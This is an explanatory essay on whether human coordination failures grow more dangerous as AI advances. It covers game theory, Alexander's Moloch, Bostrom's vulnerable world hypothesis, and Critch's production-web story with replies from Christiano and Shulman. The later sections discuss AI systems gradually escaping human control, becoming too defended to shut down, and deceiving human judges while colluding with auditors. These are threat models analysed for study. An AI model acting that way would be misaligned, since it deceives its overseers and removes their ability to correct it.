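# Does Poor Human Coordination Become More Dangerous as AI Grows More Capable?

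## Coordination failures and safety margins

A coordination failure occurs when everyone involved would prefer another available outcome, but no one can bring it about alone. When a few people at a concert stand up to see better, the people behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with much the same view as before. Everyone would rather sit, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. Companies and states get stuck in the same way in overfishing and arms races. Civilisation has survived these failures so far, but people disagree about whether it will continue to do so as artificial intelligence grows more capable, since AI could increase the damage each failure does and could also help people reach agreements that they now miss.

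A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party gains by leaving a shared task to others, so the task goes undone. For example, a shared kitchen stays dirty when each flatmate leaves the cleaning to the others. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes preparation for AI accidents as a collective-action problem because the benefits spread across society while the costs fall on the few who prepare.

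A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Street lighting is an everyday example; *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) lists national defence and the control of infectious disease among the larger ones. Experimenters study public goods with a simple game. Ten players each receive 10 euros and decide whether to put the money into a common pot, which is then tripled and divided equally among all ten. If everyone contributes, everyone leaves with 30 euros. But each contribution of 10 euros returns only 3 to the person who made it, so a player who keeps the money while the other nine contribute leaves with 37. If all ten reason this way, each leaves with the 10 euros they started with.

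An externality is an effect of an action, good or bad, on people who had no say in it. A driver who joins a busy road considers their own expected delay but ignores the few seconds their car adds to everyone else's journey. Externalities cause many coordination failures, but an externality alone is not enough to create one. A factory owner who saves money by polluting a river may prefer the present outcome to a clean river. In that case, the people downstream have a conflict with the owner that better communication will not resolve.

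### Two games and their remedies

The best-known model of a coordination failure is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them freedom if they confess and the other stays silent. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each robber, with Tanya's first and higher numbers better.

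| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Tanya confesses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 4 by confessing and 3 by keeping quiet. If Cinque confesses, Tanya gets 2 by confessing and 1 by keeping quiet. Tanya confesses in both cases, Cinque reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3.

A promise to stay silent does not help the robbers, because Tanya gains by breaking hers even if she is certain that Cinque will keep the same promise. Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose the robbers belong to a gang that punishes informers, and the punishment takes 2 points from an informer's payoff. Confessing now yields 2 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 2, so silence is the better choice whatever the other robber does. Fines, taxes and treaties with sanctions change payoffs in the same way.

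Players can sometimes punish defection themselves if they meet again. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy that sustains cooperation when the game has no fixed end: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. With the numbers in the table, this threat works as long as the chance of another round is at least one half, because the single gain of 1 from defecting then no longer outweighs the loss of 1 in every later round. The threat does not work in a last round, so repetition cannot deter a failure bad enough to prevent any further rounds.

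In an assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the others will, so the obstacle is trust. The economist Amartya Sen named the problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Philosophers often call the two-player version the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
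|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who knows that the other will hunt stag has no reason to desert, because joining in yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. The hunters can still fail to cooperate if each doubts the other. If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is better only when *p* exceeds three quarters. Two hunters who know nothing about each other and put that chance at one half will both hunt hare.

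Enforcement would also work in this game, but the hunters need only good evidence about each other, such as a visible commitment, an inspection, or a partner who sets out first. This gets harder with more partners. If success takes six partners, each independently 95% reliable, the chance that all six turn up is about 74%, which is below the threshold.

Partial enforcement can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each robber punishes the other for confessing only if he kept silent himself. The 4 in the first table falls to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, so each robber's best reply is now to do what the other does. Staying silent is the better choice for a robber who is more than 50% confident that the other will too. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008), Hammond treats this conversion as the natural aim for anyone who wants the best result for the whole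 group. A treaty that relies on its members to punish cheats has the same structure, so it needs trust as well as penalties.

### The price of anarchy

The tables show whether a group falls short. Economists and computer scientists measure the size of the shortfall with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost when each party acts for itself divided by the lowest total cost the group could achieve. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who published it in 1920.

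Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster unless every driver takes it, so selfish drivers all take it. Then *x* is 1 and everyone spends an hour.

Now let a planner choose *x*. The share *x* on the narrow road spends *x* hours each and the remaining 1 − *x* spend 1 hour each, so the average journey takes

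*x*² + (1 − *x*) hours.

The average travel time is lowest at *x* = ½, where it is 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3. The planner's split makes no driver worse off, and if the drivers swap roads on alternate days, they all average 45 minutes, so the hour-long jam is a coordination failure.

This inefficient outcome is also hard to escape without help. At the best split, the wide road takes an hour and the narrow one half an hour, so everyone on the wide road has a reason to switch, as *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) points out. A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time removes that reason by charging each driver for the delay they impose on the rest.

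For any road network in which travel time rises linearly with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however many roads there are. The maximum is about 1.63 when delay rises with the square of traffic and about 1.90 when it rises with the cube, by the formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). *When is selfish routing bad* (2017) notes that it grows without limit as the curves steepen further. Estimates for real cities are modest. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) puts the ratio at up to about 1.30 for trips across Boston and finds similar results for London and New York. *When is selfish routing bad* cites a lower estimate for Singapore, somewhere below 1.11 to 1.22.

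These ceilings assume that drivers settle into a stable pattern in which nobody gains by switching, but they may not. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues proved in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) that drivers who react strongly to their most recent delay can swing between roads indefinitely, with average delays far above the ceiling. In an experiment described in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents stayed jammed on one of two identical roads.

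The ratio can also change when nobody's behaviour does, which matters for any attempt to apply it to civilisations rather than roads. If every journey gains a fixed hour, such as a motorway stretch that all drivers share, nobody's choice changes and the group wastes the same amount of time, but the ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.14 (2 divided by 1.75). Piliouras and colleagues showed that changing payoffs without altering any player's incentives can push the ratio as high as one likes, even with two players who have two options each. The difference between the selfish outcome and the best one stays at a quarter of an hour per driver when the shared hour is added, so it is the safer number to reason with.

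### How large a loss society can absorb

That quarter of an hour is the shortfall, 0.25 per unit of stakes, where the stakes are how much an hour matters. With the same roads and the same choices, a delay that is a nuisance to commuters kills patients when the vehicles are ambulances. When the stakes grow *k*-fold and nothing else changes, the loss grows to 0.25*k*. If society can absorb a loss of 1 but cannot recover from anything larger, it reaches its limit at *k* = 4.

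The safety margin is how much worse the losses from coordination failures could become before society could no longer recover. In this example it starts at a factor of four, and it can disappear even if coordination gets no worse.

Better coordination can preserve the safety margin. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion as *k* grows, the loss stays at 0.25. The loss also stays constant on Pigou's roads as traffic grows. If there are four times as many drivers, the extra ones all take the wide road, which never clogs. The selfish total is then 4 and the best possible total is 3.75, so the waste is still 0.25, spread over four times as many people. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows the same pattern in the ratio of the selfish total to the best possible total, which peaks at 4/3 and then falls back towards 1 as traffic grows.

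In the table's middle case, coordination improves but too slowly, with the shortfall only halving each time the stakes quadruple.

| Growth in stakes (*k*) | Loss if the shortfall stays at 0.25 | Loss if the shortfall halves with each quadrupling | Loss if the shortfall shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |

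In the middle column, people coordinate better at every step but still reach the limit at *k* = 16. Evidence that AI improves coordination is therefore not enough to show that the danger is falling, because the improvement also has to keep pace with the stakes.

The limit can also change. The loss in the first column reaches the limit at *k* = 8 if society learns to absorb a loss of 2, but at *k* = 2 if society becomes more brittle and can absorb only 0.5. The dispute is therefore about three quantities: how far groups fall short of the best outcome available to them, how much harm each shortfall does, and how much harm society can absorb or undo.

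None of them has an agreed unit. For scale, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation": the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Even that need not be the point of no return, since a devastated society might rebuild. Losses also vary from year to year, so a real margin is probabilistic.

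AI could separately increase the harm from coordination failures and reduce how much harm society can absorb. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how systems that share models or data can make the same mistake at the same time, and how dependencies between institutions can then spread the damage without any AI directing it. On what society can absorb, *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that flawed governance has lasted because thinking and institutions were slow, and that advanced AI removes this "historical margin of error" by speeding everything up.

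The arithmetic depends on the assumption that a smaller shortfall is good for society, but a group can solve its own coordination failure at the expense of everyone outside it. In the example of the two robbers, the prosecutor set up the dilemma on purpose, and the bank's customers benefit when Tanya and Cinque fail to cooperate.

Five positions on the central question start from different judgements about these matters.

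1. **Growing power makes old failures unsurvivable:** people go on coordinating about as badly as before while technology raises the stakes and, as Alexander argued in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), weakens the spare resources and physical limits that used to keep destructive competition in check.
2. **Competition will remove human control:** companies and states will hand decisions to AI in steps that each make sense locally, as *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes, until no coalition is strong enough to stop or reverse the process.
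3. **AI will make agreement cheaper:** AI agents will cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it, so that people reach many bargains they now miss and the shortfall shrinks.
4. **Institutions will adapt in time:** laws, companies and habits will change as the losses become visible, reducing the shortfall and increasing what society can absorb before it reaches the limit.
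5. **Hard coordination also protects people:** the obstacles that block useful agreements also block cartels, conspirators and AI systems that might act together against people, so clearing them away could add to the danger.

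## The case that growing power makes old failures unsurvivable

Those who hold the first of these positions focus on different ways that old failures become more harmful. Alexander wrote mainly about how far competition can push people away from what they want. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered how much damage one failure could do. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* is about how much inconsistency society can absorb.

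### Four restraints on competition

Alexander's title refers to Moloch, a god to whom worshippers in the old stories sacrificed children in return for victory in war. Allen Ginsberg used the name in a poem about an inhuman civilisation, and Alexander borrowed it for the incentives that lead people to give up what they love to keep up with rivals. He found it useful to imagine a demon running the system because doing so makes it obvious that no one runs it.

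He had made the point earlier with a lake shared by 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. When all of them pollute, their profits vanish. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive to switch off the filter, and if they all do, their profits fall back to zero.

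This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party gives up something valued because rivals do. Alexander also imagines rats on a crowded island. Rats that give up making art to look for food leave slightly more offspring, and eventually no artists remain. By this logic human art and leisure should have disappeared long ago, and he gives four reasons why they have not.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that reach it first have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period of plenty, in which people can spend time on music or philosophy without losing everything to those who don't.

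Physical limits also help. A slave owner who cares only about profit still has to let slaves eat and sleep, because exhausted people produce less. Reproduction has limits too, since a woman can have only about one baby every nine months and the child then needs care for many years.

Competition sometimes happens to serve people too. An Ethiopian coffee plantation fighting for survival can't let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying its coffee, and it can't treat workers too badly or they will leave. Politicians have to please voters for similar reasons. Alexander considers this restraint fragile because it protects only what customers, workers or voters can see and act on. For example, plantations will keep adopting a pesticide that raises yields but slowly poisons coffee drinkers until somebody discovers the harm.

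The last restraint is coordination, meaning agreements plus some way of enforcing them. He regards it as the only restraint that is dependable in principle. Governments coordinate people through laws and police, and students do it by shunning cheats. But the people who run these institutions compete for jobs and votes, so they fall into traps of their own.

Technology could weaken all four. Drugs that replace sleep would raise the limit on how hard an owner can drive a worker, and robots have no such limit. If software can do a person's job, its owners can copy it as fast as they can buy hardware. Unless everyone agrees to hold back, the copies could multiply until they use up the surplus. Once machines do all the work more cheaply, companies no longer need to attract human workers, and people without wages stop mattering as customers. Better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without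 governing well.

Coordination is the only restraint that Alexander expects technology to strengthen as well as weaken, because people can find each other and organise online. He doubts that this will be enough, because people are building markets that no authority can trace or stop, and because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would hold most of the power, so nobody could enforce an agreement against it.

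These predictions differ in strength. The one about workers follows almost directly if machines become better and cheaper at everything, although people who own shares in the machines would still have money to spend. The one about copying assumes that no owner or government restricts it. *Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that a small amount of coordination could turn some of the nightmares into much better outcomes. If the copied workers were software without consciousness and people owned them, the copying would be no more tragic than using machines is today.

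Alexander argues that a society that renounced dangerous technology would lose to outsiders who kept it, so he does not conclude that people should give up AI. He thinks the only lasting solution is a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress ruinous competition. On his account, more capable AI will be either the final coordination failure or the solution to all the others, depending on what it values.

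### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey balls do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care. Once people have drawn a ball, they can't put it back.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at or above the threshold given earlier, such as the death of 15% of the world's people. The default condition has three parts:

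- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and adds that nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

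He describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball. Only two are coordination failures in the strict sense.

| Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | Coordination failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can build a weapon of mass destruction, and a few people want to use one | No |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have reason to attack before their rivals do | Yes |
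| Worse global warming | A great many people each do slight damage for private gain | Yes |
| Surprising strangelets | An invention carries a danger that nobody foresaw | No |

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, an atomic bomb requires only glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. No bargain can satisfy someone who wants destruction for its own sake, but states still need to coordinate their defence, because a state that fails to police its own territory endangers all the others.

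In the last example, a physics experiment accidentally creates strangelets, particles of a hypothetical form of matter, and they convert the whole planet into the same matter. Even a perfectly united humanity would have run the experiment, because nobody knew of the danger.

Coordination failures can also involve luck, when bad incentives lead people to risk a disaster that isn't certain to happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed them. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the wartime calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the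 matter. The project's leaders would have wanted the world to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, peace depends on nuclear submarines being very hard to find. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain much by attacking first. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a war in which both strike at once is worth 0.1, and suffering a surprise attack is worth 0. While retaliation is certain, striking first also yields about 0.1, so a side does better to wait if it sees more than a 10% chance that the other will wait too. If submarines become easy to track and striking first yields 0.9, waiting is better only when that chance exceeds 50%. This is an assurance game, and better tracking has raised the amount of trust the rivals need. If conquest also becomes profitable,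 so that striking first yields more than 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and striking is better however much the rivals trust each other. Bostrom lists AI, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might have such an effect.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, and no single emitter can cause or prevent the disaster. More generally, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but civilisation falls if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world.

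He thinks a general defence would require both global institutions strong enough to bind states and policing good enough to stop nearly every dangerous individual. Whoever held such powers could also use them for tyranny.

### What happens when friction disappears

Bostrom's examples depend on inventions that may never arrive. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* describes a danger that requires only faster versions of what people already do. Its argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

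The first step is that humanity has no consistent set of goals. The paper cites wars, colonialism and pollution, along with a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The first step has the most support, but the theorem adds less than it seems to. One of Arrow's conditions is that when everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The theorem is relevant to conflicts over who gets what, but it doesn't rule out fixing a coordination failure, because in a coordination failure everyone prefers another option to the outcome they get.

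The paper claims that societies in the past could live with contradictory policies for decades or centuries because information moved slowly, economies and governments were only loosely connected, and damage tended to stay local and partly reversible. This is plausible, but the paper asserts it without measuring this friction or comparing societies that had more of it with those that had less.

The third step is a prediction that advanced AI will speed up decisions and tie economies and governments more closely together. Whether it comes true depends partly on which decisions people hand over to AI.

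The paper does argue for its fourth step, that speed and tight connections turn hidden weaknesses into crises. It cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds caused a brief market collapse, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, when complex securities and risk models magnified hidden weaknesses. Its other examples are the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic and a 1983 false alarm in the Soviet Union's automated missile-warning system. These cases show that the mechanism is real but not how often it operates, because the paper picked systems that failed and did not count those that became faster without trouble. Society also recovered from all four, so they are evidence of a shrinking margin for error only if later failures will be larger.

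The paper considers one objection at length, which is that if everyone gets the same powerful tools, rivals may become more equal and the balance between them steadier. It answers that this works only when the contest stays the same. When new technology keeps making new kinds of action possible, it argues, a few well-organised groups tend to find them first and pull ahead. The paper appeals to history in general terms to support this claim but gives no cases.

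Even if all four steps hold, people can deliberately keep some friction. The paper recommends mandatory delays and several stages of approval for large or irreversible decisions made by AI, and notes that finance, aviation and nuclear command already accept such limits despite intense competition. But a company that removes its delays while rivals keep theirs gains speed, so preserving friction may itself be a collective-action problem.

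### The evidence for a rising danger

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), responded to Bostrom's paper soon after its first release. Hanson said he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people in technology were then warning of this trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb came out about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

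This is a good reply to "easy nukes", at least for the years before 2018. It does not address the two cases that are coordination failures, where states or billions of ordinary people cause the damage. States can afford large support teams, and in the same plot by Sandberg, the lethality of the weapons themselves rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb.

The absence of a trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The difficulty of producing the nuclear material, rather than the cost of the energy, has kept such weapons out of most hands.

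Nielsen's deeper worry is that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology that anyone might ever invent. The same is true of its rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that such a near-inevitable route to ruin is extremely unlikely to appear, even if policing and global governance stay weak. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life and thinks many technologists still assume it without argument. Bostrom's urn therefore can't supply a probability, and its best use is to identify which conditions would be dangerous.

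Hanson also objects to Bostrom's remedy, strong governance. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and he thinks extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy about the future for the same reason, since some would justify more government and others less. Bostrom concedes that his paper contains almost nothing about the drawbacks of strong governance. His best defence is that the argument supports only a narrow power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Hanson's warning is a good reason not to adopt the remedy because of this argument alone, but it doesn't settle whether old failures are becoming more dangerous.

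### Inventions that undo the danger

An invention can become more or less dangerous over time. Nielsen points out that whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on people's immune systems, and that fire is less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire service. Defenders of rapid progress build on this idea to argue that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, the safest course is to invent widely and quickly so that the antidotes arrive in time.

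The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw five at once, there is a 4/9 chance that both come out in the same handful, and the chance that the antidote comes out before or with the black ball rises to about 72%. Drawing faster also shortens the wait when the antidote comes later.

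The argument is weak because it assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone invents it. All the fish farmers on the lake know about the filter and can afford it, but the lake is still dirty. Safety is often close to a public good, as Nielsen notes, so markets supply too little of it however quickly engineers invent safeguards.

Faster invention also does not shorten the time it takes to reach agreements. Bostrom observes that states can spend decades explaining a problem, negotiating terms and winning over holdouts. Suppose society needs ten years to deal with each dangerous invention. If one arrives every ten years, society faces an average of one unresolved danger at a time. If invention speeds up fourfold and the response does not, society faces an average of four. Rapid progress therefore helps most where a single inventor can deploy the antidote without anyone else's consent, as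 with a cheap vaccine that people want for their own protection, and least where the obstacle is reaching agreement.

### Slightly unselfish people

The competitors in Alexander's examples care only about themselves, and critics of the essay reply that real people also care about others. In experiments, many players, including prison inmates, cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, even a little concern for others would let people escape most of the traps.

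In the lake example, a farmer will keep the filter on only if they value a dollar lost by the other farmers at 30 cents or more of their own money. Switching it off gains the farmer $299, the $300 saved minus $1 of extra pollution, and costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. A farmer who values each dollar of others' losses at 5 cents would count that damage as about $50, which is less than the gain, and so would switch the filter off.

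Higher stakes improve the result when the damage grows but the cost of preventing it does not, because the farmer then needs less kindness to choose prevention. If each polluter cost every farm $6 instead of $1, a farmer who switched off the filter would gain $294 and cost the others $5,994. A farmer who values others' losses at 5 cents in the dollar would count that harm as about $300, just enough to keep the filter running. This is the critics' strongest point against the claim that greater power must make the same failures worse.

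Kindness can prevent disaster only if people take into account all the harm they cause, including small losses spread over strangers. Bostrom guesses that a saving of under 1% of income could tempt half the world to cause such harm, which implies that many people do not. He adds that if people would refuse a saving of 2% instead of 1%, this would prevent disaster only when the saving on offer fell between those two figures. Kindness helps even less with "easy nukes", where he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

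Competition can also drive out kind people. A farm that earns $999 while its neighbours earn $699 can undercut them or buy them out. After a few years, the outcome depends less on the average farmer's conscience than on the consciences of those who still own farms, as with Alexander's rats. This argument is strongest where rivals can drive each other out of business. It is weaker for countries, which rarely disappear because they tax or regulate more than their neighbours.

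The critics' second suggestion, a contract, works even for selfish farmers. It would bind nobody until all 1,000 had signed, and a court would fine anyone who later switched off a filter. A farmer who signs loses nothing if the others refuse, and makes a profit of $700 instead of zero if they agree. States can write such a contract too, but they have no court that can force a great power to keep it. The Cold War superpowers all accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and Bostrom estimates that giving up all or most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. After several decades of effort, they had agreed only to limited reductions.

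## The case that competition will remove human control

Leaders who failed to agree on disarmament during the Cold War could try again the following year, because they still controlled their weapons, economies and governments. Some AI researchers fear that competition could take away this ability to try again. Companies and states would hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people could no longer take them back. Society would lose its ability to recover from failures to coordinate, even though no single disaster had occurred.

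### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how competition might remove human control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several powers have advanced AI and none of them is in charge.

His story begins with software that can study a company's finances, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes. Soon it does most of their work, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind.

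The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Together they supply materials, land, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing, forming a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

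In the comments beneath the post, Critch explained that the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to do more without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the directors want, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange a deal. Critch pointed to competition law as one obstacle.

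Critch's description fits two different games, which call for different remedies. If a board can take its rivals' customers by being the only one to drop its meetings, the boards are in a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties. If each board would be happy to keep its meetings as long as the others did, they are in an assurance game, and an inspector who confirms that the meetings still take place might be enough.

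For a while, people seem to benefit. Goods become very cheap. The companies pay each other in digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine, and courts that judge competition cases by the effect on consumers can find no harm. Directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies keep expanding until they have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

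### A process that does not depend on who takes part

Critch calls the force behind this story a "robust agent-agnostic process". A process is robust if it keeps going when someone disturbs it, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that friend catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away.

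He retells the production web with different details to show that each version has the same two properties. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In every version, competition rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, so people lose control to the same extent, though in a different order. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, commented as tkgilbert that the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, unions and regulators, explains such a failure better than the choices of particular companies do.

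War can follow the same pattern. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Because of these promises, the false alarm leads to catastrophe whether a machine retaliates automatically or an officer follows public orders to do so.

Critch thinks people probably need two remedies. The first is to make sure every company and AI system has strong preferences against pushing humanity aside. The second is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, since better-behaved companies will struggle to survive if their rivals gain by behaving badly.

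Telling a story in several ways does not make its ending more likely, because the author chose every ending. Critch's versions all assume that somebody always adopts the most efficient method. One reviewer, who admired the post enough to assign it to everyone they mentored, found this assumption unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what they do. The reviewer expected that more detailed stories could resolve most of these problems.

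### Would a faithful AI let this happen?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, replied beneath the post that the machines in the story are failing their own owners. An AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would also automate everything and produce as cheaply as possible, but it would then let the shareholders decide how to use the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano also asked why it wouldn't explain to the board where events were heading, since the outcome would be catastrophic for the owners too. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the same point.

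The missing board meetings did not change his mind. He sees two kinds of AI as central examples of what alignment research is meant to prevent: one that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and one that takes its owner's property and gives it back only if the owner checks every day.

Another commenter replied that companies today pursue a high share price, which can differ from what is good for their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by harming the society its shareholders live in. This is a good warning against telling an AI to maximise the share price, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who was describing an AI that serves its owners' wishes as a whole.

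Critch also worried that companies focused only on growth would outgrow those that spend money on human welfare. Christiano thought this would happen too slowly to matter. He estimated that if someone saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, their share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If everyone lives on investments that earn the same return, the fall is smaller, about 31%.

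A larger gap in saving gives a very different result. Christiano put the world's saving rate at the time at only 25%. People who reinvested a quarter of their returns would become ten times richer while rivals who reinvested everything became 10,000 times richer, so their wealth relative to those rivals would fall by 99.9%. Christiano answers that safety and a good standard of living cost little compared with the wealth of such an economy, so people could save nearly everything and still live well. He adds that taxes usually move more than enough money from high savers to low savers to make up the difference. His argument therefore depends on people either choosing to save heavily or keeping the power to tax those who do.

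Christiano does expect serious trouble if alignment turns out to be hard. A week after Critch's post, he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had drafted some months earlier and considered similar to Critch's story in many ways. In Christiano's story, AI systems learn to make the world look good to human judges instead of making it good. For example, an automated factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People correct each deception as they find it, until the systems are too powerful to correct. Both stories involve a failure of coordination, because people don't agree to stop, and a failure of alignment, because the systems don't serve them. Fixing either problem might prevent the disaster, so much of the argument between Christiano and Critch was about which one researchers should work on.

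### Governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society, extended Christiano's argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year in 2021, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Highly capable and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, including them. Shulman thought that the major governments were few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to impose it on everyone else. They could also be cautious and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

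He named two ways this could fail. AI might let small companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks, although he thought they probably wouldn't. Even so, he estimated that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would remove a large majority of the risk. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed how trustworthy AI advisers could transform government and could have helped the world avoid COVID-19.

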